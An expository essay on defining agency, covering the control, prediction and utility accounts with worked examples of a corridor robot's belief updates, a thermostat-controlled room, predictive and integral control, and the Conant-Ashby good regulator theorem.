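# What makes a system an agent: control, prediction and utility

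## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

An agent, in the loose sense that AI research shares with biology and philosophy, is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, define agency itself as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. Human beings have that capacity if anything does. Among machines and everyday objects the matter is much less clear, and researchers have no agreed rule for deciding it. Five cases bring out the difficulty:

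- A rock rolls down a hill. Gravity and the shape of the slope fix its path.
- A doorstop holds a door open, which is what its owner wants, and it does so by lying there.
- A thermostat holds a room near a chosen temperature, by turning a heater on when the room gets too cold and off again when it is warm enough.
- A chess engine works toward checkmate and plans many moves ahead.
- A language model, which is a neural network that its developers have trained to predict the next word or word-fragment of a text, writes an essay when someone asks for one.

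The question is which systems act as agents, and what decides it. An observer can describe any system as trying to do something, but the description is more useful for some systems than for others. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the example of a falling stone. Someone who thinks the stone "wants" to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, while Newtonian physics gives the path directly. A thermostat can be described at about equal length as a mechanism (if the temperature is below the setting, start heating) or by its goal (keep the temperature close to the setting). For a good chess program, the goal is the more useful description. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) notes that an opponent who has no hope of tracing the program's workings can still predict many of its moves by working out the best move given the rules and aims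 of chess.

Physics alone does not settle which systems are agents. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) assumes that the same laws hold in every region of space, whether or not it contains a human being, and asks what makes some regions agents. Regions with and without agents do seem to differ, since those without are usually far less dangerous.

Existing definitions disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent. The traditional definition in AI requires only that an agent perceive its environment and act on it, and *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) points out that a thermostat qualifies. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes a formal standard that defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) excludes thermostats and reserves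 the word for systems that model the world, compare the consequences of different actions and select the action that best serves their goals. A chess engine that searches ahead meets this last definition, at least within chess.

### The loop between a system and its environment

Formal treatments of agency mostly begin from the same picture. Time runs in steps. At each step the environment is in some *state*, meaning everything about it that affects what happens next. The system receives an *observation*, which depends on the state, and produces an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, which depends on the old state, the action and perhaps chance. A *policy* is the rule by which the system picks its next action from what it has observed and done so far. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, writes it as π(a | h), the probability of action a after the history h. Control engineers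 use the same picture but call the environment the plant and the action the control signal.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, reduce the loop to two coupled machines, a system and its environment. The system has a set of internal states and two rules. One rule determines the action from the current internal state, and the other computes the next internal state from the current one and the incoming sensor value. The environment has its own states and a single rule, which maps its current state and the system's action to a new state and a sensor value.

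Almost anything fits this format, even a doorstop, which has one internal state, one possible action and one possible sensor value. Being part of the loop therefore doesn't show that a system is an agent.

The format also requires someone to draw a boundary between the two machines, and the right place for it is often not obvious. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the training of systems by numerical reward), gives the general rule that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. A robot's motors, linkages and sensors therefore usually fall outside the agent, as do an animal's muscles and skeleton. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not its knowledge. For example, someone may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. The boundary also depends on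 the purpose of the analysis, so a driver's actions might be defined as presses on the pedals, torques at the tyres, muscle twitches or choices of destination.

### A robot in a corridor

We can define the remaining terms with a small example from *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998). Four squares lie in a row, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east, and square 3 has a star on it. A robot, which the paper calls just "the agent", can try to move east or west. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9. Otherwise, the robot moves one square in the opposite direction. If a wall blocks the movement, the robot stays where it is.

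The state is the square the robot is on. The *goal* is the condition that the robot's behaviour is supposed to bring about, which here is being on the star. The robot's *world model* is whatever information in it can be used to predict the effects of its possible actions. Here, that information is a map of the four squares and the figures 0.9 and 0.1.

A *disturbance* is an outside influence that pushes a variable away from its setpoint, the value at which a controller tries to hold it. Here the variable is the robot's position and the setpoint is square 3. A kick from a passer-by that sends the robot back to square 1 is a disturbance, and so is a slip of the wheels if the wheels are on the environment's side of the boundary.

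A system's goal and its world model can go wrong separately. Levine's example is a delivery drone, which can carry a pizza or a bomb depending on its goal. Even with a harmless goal, it will set the pizza down in traffic if its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. Philosophers make much the same distinction between desires and beliefs. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) describes a belief as representing how the world is, and a desire as representing a state to be reached or ranking several such states.

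The robot in the example has only two possible observations, star and no star, so squares 1, 2 and 4 all look the same to it. This is *partial observation*, which is normal for anything with a body because sensors have a short reach and make mistakes. Kaelbling and colleagues also describe an office robot to which a corridor sometimes looks like a corner and a T-junction like an L-junction. A system with partial observation needs memory. It can combine its past actions and observations with its world model to keep a *belief state*, which is a probability for each state the world might be in.

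Suppose the corridor robot starts on one of the three blank squares, each equally likely, moves east and sees no star. It could be on square 1, if it started there and slipped against the wall or started on square 2 and slipped back. Those two routes have a total probability of 1/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 0.1, or about 0.067. It could be on square 2 if it started on square 1 (1/3 × 0.9 = 0.3), or on square 4 if it started there and could go no further (also 0.3). The remaining third of the probability is that it reached the star, which the blank observation rules out. Rescaling the other three probabilities to add up to one gives the second row below, and repeating the procedure gives the third.

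| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 (star) | Square 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After one move east, no star | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After two moves east, no star | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

The general rule is b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s). Here b is the old belief state and b′ is the new one, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when a leads to s′. T and O are part of the world model and stay fixed while the belief changes.

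After the second move the robot's best action has changed, although it still sees the same blank floor. A move west would now reach the star with probability of about 0.68, and a move east with about 0.22. A policy that used only the latest observation could not switch. If its rule were "no star, go east", a robot that started on square 4 would push at the wall until a slip freed it, which takes ten moves on average. A properly computed belief state is all the memory the robot needs because, as Kaelbling and colleagues point out, further data about the past would add nothing about where it is now.

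### Three accounts of agency

On the control account, an agent is a system that regulates, meaning that its actions depend on the gap between a measured state and a target state and tend to close that gap. With a world model, it can also respond to gaps it predicts. The forum post *Feedback is central to agency* describes an agent as a device whose behaviour depends on the consequences of that behaviour, in a way that moves the device and its surroundings toward a target configuration in a wide variety of environments.

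In the prediction account, which comes from theoretical neuroscience, an agent is a predictor that acts to make its predictions true. The corridor robot's goal would be a probability distribution over observations, with nearly all the probability on seeing the star. Seeing a blank square would then have high *surprise* (minus the logarithm of the probability that the distribution gave it), and the robot would move to reduce its expected surprise.

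In the utility account, which comes from economics and game theory, an agent is a utility maximiser. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, such as 1 for reaching the star and 0 for missing it, and the agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility according to its world model.

All three describe the corridor robot without strain. The harder test is what they make of the rock, the doorstop and the language model.

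### What a good definition should do

A definition has to exclude something if it is to sort the five cases. Abel and colleagues show how easily a definition can include everything. An observer can say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock, and that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so. If every such goal counts, everything is an agent.

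Sorting systems into agents and non-agents also requires stating exactly which system is being judged, because "language model" can refer to two quite different systems. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, separates the bare model, which maps a prompt to a response and keeps no state, from the same model inside a persistent loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting. A growing number of deployed AI systems use such a loop. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) goes further and treats the bare model as only a world model, without the interface to the world that even a thermostat has in its sensor and switch.

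Most people who work on the question also allow for degrees of agency. Levine puts the thermostat, the chess engine and the human being on one scale, and Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, also treat agency as a spectrum. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) argues instead that a system with some agent-like qualities still differs in kind from one that has agency. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a scale can include zero, so the doorstop may have no agency while the thermostat and the chess engine have different amounts.

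The most demanding requirement is that calling a system an agent should help predict what it will do in new conditions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compares a firm that sets its price to maximise profit with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The firm's price is optimal for profit, and the rock's size is optimal for stopping the water. If the pipe were widened, the rock would let water past, whereas if customers became more sensitive to price, the firm would probably change its price once it found out. A useful definition should distinguish the two, which a record of past success cannot do. Kenton and colleagues want such a definition for safety analysis, because a system that competently pursues a goal can become dangerous in conditions its designers did not anticipate.

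Whether a system is an agent is a different question from whether it is conscious or morally responsible. Dennett's way of predicting the chess computer's moves from its goals and information works equally well whether or not the computer has any experience, and an opponent can use it without supposing that the computer could fairly be blamed for its moves.

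## Agency as feedback control of present and future states

The control account grew out of engineering work in the Second World War. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device for anti-aircraft guns that would use an aircraft's track to predict where it would be when a shell arrived. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this project led to a short essay that the two wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. The essay became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

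Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, wanted to make "purpose" a usable scientific word again. Teleology, or explanation by purposes, had a bad name because it seemed to require causes that come after their effects. The essay avoids this problem by classifying behaviour by an object's inputs and outputs, without considering how the object is built. It defines "behaviour" as any change of an object relative to its surroundings. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that by this definition even a motionless object behaves if other things move around it.

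Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as when someone throws a stone. The doorstop and the rolling rock are passive. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal, which the essay defines as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A clock has a use, but its hands don't move towards any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but it can also fire at random, so the purpose isn't intrinsic to the gun. A torpedo that seeks its target has an intrinsic purpose.

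Unlike the gun, the torpedo uses *negative feedback*. Its distance from the goal at each moment, the margin of error, controls what it does next, and the correction opposes the error. (Positive feedback adds to a signal instead of correcting it.) The essay suggests that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, but it also includes a class of purposeful behaviour without any, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is over before a correction could reach the muscles. Presumably the snake needs a signal from the frog before the strike but not during it.

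### A room with a heater

A toy model of a heated room shows what negative feedback does. Let T be the temperature indoors and O the temperature outdoors. At each time step the room loses a tenth of the difference between them and gains whatever the heater supplies:

next T = T + 0.1(O − T) + heat

Suppose it is 5° outside and the owner wants the room at 20°. At 20° the room loses 1.5° per step, so a heater that always adds 1.5° per step will hold it there. If the temperature outside then falls to −5°, the heater still adds only 1.5° per step, so the room cools to 19° after one step and 18.1° after two, and eventually settles at 10°.

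A controller with a setpoint of 20° can replace the fixed heater. At each step it measures the temperature, T, and subtracts it from the setpoint to get the *error signal*. It then multiplies the error by a constant, the *gain*, to get the amount of heat. With a gain of 0.4, the heat is 0.4(20 − T), so a room at 15° gets 2 units and a room at 18° gets 0.8. The next measurement starts the cycle again. The room settles where the heat supplied equals the heat lost, at T = 16 + 0.2 × O, where O is the outside temperature. That is 17° when it is 5° outside, and 15° when it is −5°.

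The table adds two disturbances that neither heater was designed for. An open window doubles the rate of heat loss, and a room full of guests adds 1° per step.

| Conditions | Temperature with fixed heat of 1.5 | Temperature with heat of 0.4(20 − T) | Heat the controller supplies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5° outside | 20° | 17° | 1.2 |
| −5° outside | 10° | 15° | 2.0 |
| 5° outside, window open | 12.5° | 15° | 2.0 |
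| 5° outside, guests | 30° | 19° | 0.4 |

The fixed heater does better than the controller in the one situation its output was calculated for, and much worse in the others. The controller's rule has no term for the weather, the window or the guests, and doesn't need one, because they all affect the temperature it measures. The main practical argument for feedback is that it resists disturbances nobody listed in advance.

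The temperature never quite reaches 20°, because at 20° the error and the heat would both be zero. A higher gain narrows the gap (a gain of 0.9 gives 18.5° when it is 5° outside), but too high a gain makes the temperature swing back and forth. Integral control, which adds up past errors, can eliminate the gap.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the general rule in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* as u = K(r − y), where u is the corrective action, K the gain, r the setpoint and y the measured value. They note that without feedback, the effects of disturbances accumulate without limit unless the controlled system is stable by itself. The toy room is stable by itself, so it stops cooling at 10°.

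### What feedback cannot do

When it is 30° outside, the controller's rule calls for a heat of −0.8. A heater can't supply that, so the room warms to 30° even though the error signal is correct. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby generalized this kind of limit into a law. He defined a system's *variety* as the logarithm of the number of its states that an observer can tell apart. His *law of requisite variety*, as Wang and colleagues state it, is that the variety left in the outcome is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the regulator.

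For example, suppose that eight kinds of weather each call for a different amount of heat, and the heater has only two settings. The disturbances have a variety of 3 bits and the regulator has 1 bit, which leaves at least 2 bits in the outcome. Whatever rule the regulator uses to choose between the settings, the room will have four or more different temperatures across the eight kinds of weather, provided that any given setting produces a different temperature in each kind.

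Ashby also described regulation as keeping variables within limits rather than at a single value. An organism survives as long as a few essential variables, such as its body temperature, stay within their limits, and they can vary a good deal inside them. Ashby called a system *ultrastable* if it has two loops that work at different speeds. The fast loop deals with routine disturbances. If it keeps failing, the slow loop changes something more basic. In the toy room, a slow loop might raise the gain from 0.4 to 0.9 after a week of readings at 15°. Wang and colleagues have their slow loop revise the acceptable limits themselves, which is riskier because the system could always succeed by widening them.

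### Searching for what is not there

Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that behaviour needs "signals from the goal" to direct it. This is true of a torpedo homing on a ship, because the ship reflects or emits something that the torpedo detects. Taylor's best-known objection is that in many purposeful activities the object sought is absent. Someone can search a coat for keys that are on the kitchen table, or spend years looking for the philosopher's stone. The search has a purpose, but an object that isn't there can't send signals, and the searcher can't reach a correlation with it.

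In their reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complain that Taylor objected to nearly everything in the 1943 essay. They also extend purposeful behaviour to some passive objects, such as a compass needle. This makes the original problem worse, because if a needle that swings north has a purpose, it is hard to see why a rock that rolls downhill doesn't.

A better answer puts the goal inside the system. The American control theorist William Powers made this the centre of a theory of behaviour in a 1973 book. *Living Control Systems* (Powers, 1989) describes a comparator that subtracts the sensed signal from a *reference signal*, and the difference drives the output that opposes disturbances. The reference signal is a physical state of the controller, like the position of a dial. On this view, a person looking for keys compares what the hand feels with a stored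 specification of what keys feel like. The comparison gives an error wherever the keys are, even if they are out of reach, and the search continues until the error disappears or something else stops it.

The toy room has the same feature. Nothing in it is at 20°, and in most weather nothing will be. If the goal were whatever temperature the room finally reached, it would be 17° one week and 15° the next. With an internal reference, we can say that the goal was 20° all along and the controller fell short. An account of purpose has to allow for failure, which is hard to do if goals are defined as final conditions.

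Explaining purpose by an internal reference conflicts with Rosenblueth and colleagues' aim of identifying purposes without looking inside the object, because the reference is part of the object's construction. An observer who can't open the controller has to infer the reference from how the system responds to disturbances. The search for the philosopher's stone is also harder to explain this way than the search for the keys. A reference signal specifies a perception, so the alchemist must have some test for what would count as the stone, and a philosopher may still ask what makes an internal state a specification of the stone.

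Powers summed up the theory by calling behaviour the control of perception, which reverses the usual view that perceptions control behaviour. A system varies its actions to keep its perceptions roughly steady. In the last column of the table, the heat varies fivefold, from 0.4 to 2.0, while the temperature stays between 15° and 19°. Likewise, a driver in a gusty crosswind constantly adjusts the wheel to keep the same view of the lane.

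In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, Yin describes organisms as collections of such feedback systems and argues that linear causation, which much of psychology and neuroscience assumes, does not apply to them. This is too strong as a claim about physics, because causes still come before their effects in the toy room. Each temperature determines the heat, and the temperature, weather and heat together determine the next temperature. But Yin's argument is right as a warning to experimenters. Someone who recorded only the first two rows of the table for the controlled room would find that more heat goes with a colder room, and might conclude that the heater cools it.

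### From reacting to anticipating

A thermostat reacts to errors that have already happened, but some feedback systems also predict. Rosenblueth and colleagues ranked feedback systems by how much they predict. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse will be, which they call first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower must also foresee the stone's path. A bloodhound on a trail makes no prediction of this sort, since a scent gives it information about space but not time.

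In engineering, the corresponding method is *predictive control*. The controller uses a world model to predict the result of each available action and picks the action whose predicted result is closest to the setpoint. It then measures again and repeats the calculation.

Suppose the heater has seven settings, from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.5, and the controller's model uses the room's equation and the outdoor temperature. The room is at 17° and it is 5° outside. The model predicts 15.8° with the heater off and 18.8° with it fully on, so the controller picks 3. At the next step it picks 2.5, which brings the room to 19.9°, and after that it keeps the heater at 1.5. The three-degree gap is gone because the model includes the heat that the room loses even when the error is zero.

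This controller still looks only one step ahead. Suppose a forecast says that the temperature outdoors will be −25° for two steps, starting after the next one. The room is at 20°. Holding it there in such cold would take 4.5 units of heat per step, and the heater can supply only 3. A controller that looks one step ahead picks 1.5 now, because that gives exactly 20°, and then runs the heater at full power while the room falls to 18.5° and 17.15°. A controller that compares whole three-step plans turns the heater full on at once:

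| | Now | Next step | First cold step | Second cold step | Total distance from 20° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looks one step ahead | 20° | 20° | 18.5° | 17.15° | 4.35 |
| Looks three steps ahead | 20° | 21.5° | 19.85° | 18.37° | 3.28 |

The second controller moves the room away from its setpoint on purpose. A rule that only reduces the current error would not do this, because the current error is zero.

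Predictive control can work with an imperfect model because it keeps the feedback loop. If someone opens the window and the model still uses the old rate of heat loss, every prediction is too warm. Each new measurement shows the room colder than expected, so the controller supplies more heat. When it is 5° outside, the room stays between about 18.5° and 18.8°. With the fixed heater, which relies on one calculation made in advance, the room falls to 12.5°.

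### Bach's definition of an agent

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach distinguishes an agent from a mere controller by its control of future states. In a 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he describes an agent as "a controller with a set point generator" and gives the thermostat as the simplest kind of controller. A thermostat has no model and minimises only the deviation from its setpoint in the next moment. To minimise deviation over a longer time, a controller must model what is going to happen. Bach's example is a person whose setpoint is to be comfortable in life, and who may have to become uncomfortable first. Preheating a room is a smaller example of controlling a future state.

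A second interview, Clearer Thinking's *Is the universe a computer?* (2022), puts more weight on the model. There Bach holds that a controller becomes an agent when it can make a model of the future, because it can then work out that its actions lead the future to branch and that some branches are preferable to others. *Joscha on Self*, a collection of Bach's remarks, has the shortest version, "a control system for future states", and a longer one that puts the parts together. An agent consists of

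- a source of setpoints,
- a controller that acts to reduce deviations from them, and
- a model with which the controller can predict future deviations.

A thermostat lacks the third part, and arguably the first, since someone else sets the target temperature. A chess engine has a model of the rules and compares branches of the game. The opponent's replies are the disturbances, and a won position is the setpoint. Bach's definition therefore separates two systems that the 1943 classification groups together as purposeful machines, although that classification also distinguished machines that predict from those that don't.

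Predictive control does not involve the backward causation that gave teleology its bad name. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* describes the worry that a goal seems to determine a process and yet lies in the process's future. To a Newtonian scientist, the influence of a state that doesn't exist yet looks mystical. But a predictive controller acts on a stored setpoint and a prediction calculated from past and present measurements, both of which exist before the action. If the forecast is wrong and the cold spell never comes, the three-step controller will still have heated the room to 21.5°, because it acted on the forecast.

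Biologists have given a similar answer for organisms. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) recounts Ernst Mayr's view that an evolved programme, which exists before the process starts, guides a goal-directed process such as a salmon's return to its home stream. Mayr held that negative feedback makes such a process more precise but is not its essence. The snake's strike fits this view rather well, since it has a goal and runs without correction. The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that the knee reflex is also programmed but doesn't seem to have a goal. Bach's definition excludes the knee reflex, because the reflex involves no comparison of futures. It includes the strike only if the snake's choice of when and where to strike counts as part of the behaviour.

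### Marbles, rooms and trees

A broader approach looks at where the whole system ends up, without singling out a controller. The AI researcher Alex Flint calls something an *optimising system* if it tends to move from a large set of starting points toward a much smaller set of target configurations, and continues to do so when disturbed along the way. Flint counts everything involved as part of the system, so builders and a half-finished house together form an optimising system, and nobody has to decide first which part is the agent. Nagel had used much the same properties to identify goal-directed systems. *Plasticity* is the ability to reach the goal from several starting points and by several routes, and *persistence* is the ability to stay on course despite disturbances.

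A marble in a bowl poses a problem because it does this too. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the side, and it rolls back after a nudge. Nagel thought the marble should not count as goal-directed and added a condition to exclude it, but Okasha finds that condition somewhat obscure. The marble is less of a problem for Flint, because "optimising system" is meant to cover more than agents. In an essay on how physical systems can have goals, Bach also distinguishes goals from attractor states, the states a system settles into by its own dynamics.

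Even with the fixed heater, the toy room returns to 20° after someone briefly opens the door, just as the marble returns to the bottom of the bowl, so a return after a push doesn't show control. The two heaters differ when conditions change permanently. If the outdoor temperature falls by ten degrees and stays there, the room settles ten degrees lower with the fixed heater but only two degrees lower with the controlled one. Tilting the bowl also moves the marble's resting point, and nothing in the bowl counteracts the change. The controlled room also has a separate part that holds the setpoint, so someone can rewire or reset that part and see whether the room's behaviour changes accordingly.

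The definition in *Feedback is central to agency* requires success in many environments, so it includes this sort of robustness. The post distinguishes three designs for a self-driving car. If the route is precisely known and the road is empty, engineers can hard-code every turn, as with the fixed heater. If there is other traffic, the car can react to its sensors and move left when a vehicle comes too close on the right. Actual self-driving cars simulate many possible plans, choose one and then monitor the results. The post calls this a *two-level adaptive system*, because the search for a plan is itself a process that homes in on a target, a plan that works. The post also notes a complication absent from the toy room, which is that other drivers respond to the car, so the simulation has to predict a world that its own output will change.

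The same post warns against treating the third design as the only serious one. A tree grows less where something blocks its light, replaces a lost limb and sends its roots elsewhere when the water moves. As far as anyone knows, it runs no internal search, yet the post judges it more robust than any machine. The tree is therefore a strong case of feedback without an explicit model of the future. Whether it is an agent by Bach's definition depends on what counts as a model. Bach interprets this broadly and thinks that agents exist at every level of life from the cell upward. But if the tree qualifies because it must somehow model the future, the definition can no longer easily exclude the thermostat.

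### Where the setpoints come from

A bare language model has no feedback loop, so it fails the control account's test unless developers add one. In the agents that Wang and colleagues describe, the model writes code, a compiler returns an error message, and the message joins the text from which the model produces its next action. The feedback here is words instead of a number. Even with all these parts in place, the loop can be open, because the result may have no effect on what the model does next. Wang and colleagues use the term *feedback blindness* for language models' tendency to repeat a plan without taking the result into account.

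The agent can learn from the compiler message how far its code is from working, but not why it should be writing that code. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) describes this as a general limit of the cybernetic account, since feedback explains how a system approaches an active target but not which of several possible targets should become active. Ferreira imagines a personal assistant that receives, within a short time, a critical warning from a system at work, a health alert because its user hasn't moved for hours, and a burst of family messages about a school event. Each could define an error to reduce. Nothing in the signals fixes their order of priority, which would change if the family wrote that a child was on the way to hospital.

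Powers's theory partly explains where setpoints come from by arranging controllers in a hierarchy, in which the output of a higher controller sets the reference signal of a lower one. A driver's aim of staying in the lane sets a target angle for the wheel, which sets target positions for the arms. Higher setpoints therefore explain most of the lower ones, but the chain has to end in references that no controller in the system has set. Evolution may have fixed these references in an animal, while a thermostat's owner sets its reference with the dial, which raises the question of whose goal the setpoint is. Bach calls the missing part a "set point generator" and makes it a condition of agency, but this does not yet explain how the generator produces setpoints.

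## Whether a good controller must have a model

On Bach's definition, an agent differs from a thermostat partly in having a model of the future. If regulation itself required a model, every working thermostat would have one, and this difference would disappear. A well-known theorem in cybernetics appears to show that regulation does require a model. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, aimed to show that making a model is necessary rather than optional. On this view, an engineer who has to control the traffic around an airport would first have to model it, and a brain could keep its owner alive only by modelling its surroundings.

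Many researchers have taken the title literally, although the proof supports much less than it claims. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* lists works in neuroscience, psychology and robotics that cite the theorem to support the claim that good control requires an internal model. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) also accepts the theorem, and describes a thermostat as containing a model of room temperature.

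### What Conant and Ashby proved

The theorem is about the state S of a system, the action R of a regulator, and an outcome Z that S and R determine together. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, S includes the bird's flight, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is a hit or a miss. Conant and Ashby first call a regulator good if it keeps the outcome inside a set of good outcomes. Their proof uses a different criterion, which is that the regulator makes the *entropy* of the outcome as small as possible:

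H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is. It is zero if the outcome is always the same, and one bit if there are only two possible outcomes and they are equally likely.

Suppose the toy room has a heater with two settings, the outside temperature is equally likely to be 5° or −5°, and the outcome is the temperature at which the room settles.

| Heat per step | 5° outside | −5° outside |
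| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 20° | 10° |
| 2.5 | 30° | 20° |

A regulator that supplies 1.5 in mild weather and 2.5 in cold weather gets 20° every time, so the entropy is zero. One that always supplies 1.5 gets 20° half the time and 10° the other half, for an entropy of one bit. One that chooses between 1.5 and 2.5 by tossing a coin gets 10°, 20° or 30° with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, for an entropy of 1.5 bits.

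The theorem states that, among regulators that minimize the entropy of the outcome, the simplest choose their action as a deterministic function of the state. If a regulator sometimes responded to the same state with actions that led to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by always taking the action whose outcome is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore gets only one outcome from each state. It might still choose at random between two actions with the same outcome, such as switching on either of two identical heating coils, but this randomness doesn't lower the entropy. Without it, each state has one action, so R = h(S) for some function h.

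In the theorem, "model" means only this function. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models even in this sense, though they call those regulators unnecessarily complex. The "every" in their title is therefore too strong by their own account.

### Why a function is not yet a model

A regulator's action can be a function of the system's state even if the action never changes. Thobani imagines a golf green whose slopes carry the ball into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest optimal regulator keeps the putter at one arbitrary angle, say 63 degrees. That angle is a constant function of the hole's position, so it contains no information about where the hole is. A doorstop heavy enough to hold a door in any wind also passes the test, because it does the same thing in every wind.

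At the other extreme, Wentworth (2021) notes in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* that a regulator that merely copies the system's state to its output also passes, however complex the system is, because the proof gives the regulator direct access to the complete state. Wentworth first repairs this by giving the regulator other data from which it could work out the state. The theorem then shows that the regulator behaves *as if* it first reconstructed the state and then acted on it. But a fixed table of responses would behave the same way without reconstructing anything.

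Direct access to the state also makes the theorem a poor fit for ordinary thermostats. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* interprets the set-up as a thermostat that measures changes in the outside temperature, whereas most thermostats measure the room. Conant and Ashby knew the difference and considered correcting errors a primitive method, because the error has to occur first. Their example of the better method is a cow in a stream of icy air. Its skin senses the cold and its body produces more heat, so its blood temperature rises without falling first.

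Low entropy also need not mean success. In the toy room, a heater that supplied 0.5 in mild weather and 1.5 in cold weather would hold the room at 10° in both, so the entropy would be zero even though the owner would be cold. A comment on Wentworth's post gives the example of a regulator that reliably leaves the streets full of garbage. Another reader replied that "regulator" here means something that keeps outcomes regular, which is a fair reading of the 1970 definition. On that reading, the theorem has no direct bearing on whether a system achieves a goal. Wentworth answered that a suitable choice of Z can turn maximising expected utility into minimising entropy, but that the original proof does not work with that choice.

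### When a controller has to remember

In Wentworth's main repair, the regulator receives its information in two rounds. It first gets data X about the state S and stores a memory M. It then gets Y, which determines the task, and must choose an action using only M and Y. Storing information uses resources, so M should contain as little as possible without making the action any worse.

For example, suppose a controller looks after a garden. It reads its instruments in the afternoon, and the readings put the chance of frost at 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8. At dusk it learns the cost of covering the plants that night, as a fraction of the damage frost would do. Covering them is worthwhile if the chance of frost exceeds that fraction.

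If the cost is always 0.5, the controller only has to remember whether the chance was 0.8, because it leaves the plants uncovered at both 0.1 and 0.3. If the cost might also be 0.2, then 0.1 and 0.3 call for different decisions, and the controller must remember which of the three values it was. It never has to distinguish two sets of readings that both gave 0.3.

The general argument is the same. If two sets of data give the same probabilities for S, the same action is best in every task, so a minimal memory stores them as the same state. If they give different probabilities and the best action differs in at least one possible task, the memory must store them as different states. M therefore corresponds one to one with the probability distribution P(S | X), the same kind of belief state that the corridor robot kept. The theorem doesn't specify how M encodes this distribution, so three coloured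 lamps would work as well as three numbers in the garden controller.

The word "model" fits much better here, since the memory contains exactly what can be learned about the world from the data. But the result holds only if the regulator decides optimally, stores no more than it needs, and faces tasks so varied that every difference in belief matters for at least one of them. It does not apply to a thermostat, which has a single task and gets all the information it needs when it needs it.

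The comments on Wentworth's post discuss a neural network, which fits the conditions more closely but still only roughly. Its training data are X, its learned weights are M, and it later has to classify new images. One commenter noted that the training examples may not be varied enough to make every difference matter, in which case the network would store information about the world only to the extent that that information had affected performance.

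### What an integral controller stores

Control engineers have a separate result, the *internal model principle*, which B. A. Francis and W. M. Wonham published in 1976. The toy room shows the idea once it has an *integral* controller, which closes the gap that the earlier controller left below 20°. At each step it supplies

heat = 0.4 × error + stored heat

and then adds a tenth of the error to the stored heat. The table starts with the room settled at 20° and follows it after the temperature outside drops from 5° to −5°.

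| Steps after the drop | Room | Stored heat | Heat supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20.0° | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 19.0° | 1.50 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 18.5° | 1.60 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 18.6° | 2.07 | 2.62 |
| 10 | 19.8° | 2.51 | 2.60 |
| Settled | 20.0° | 2.50 | 2.50 |

The stored heat value grows while the room is too cold and settles only when the error is zero. It must then equal the heat the room loses at 20°, which is 1.5 units per step when it is 5° outside and 2.5 when it is −5°. Although the controller has no outdoor thermometer, someone who knew how quickly the room loses heat could work out the outdoor temperature from the stored value.

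But that inference can be wrong, because the stored heat value depends on how much heat the room needs, whatever the reason. If someone opens the window when it is 5° outside and doubles the rate of heat loss, the value settles at 3, as it would with the window closed and −10° outside.

Engineers use "internal model" to mean the rule that the stored heat follows once the error is zero. The rule is that it stays the same, and a steady outdoor temperature follows that rule too. Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025), in *Regulation without calibration*, write the rule as θ̇ = 0 and point out that it can generate any constant signal without calibration, so nobody has to tell the controller in advance whether it will need 1.5 or 2.5.

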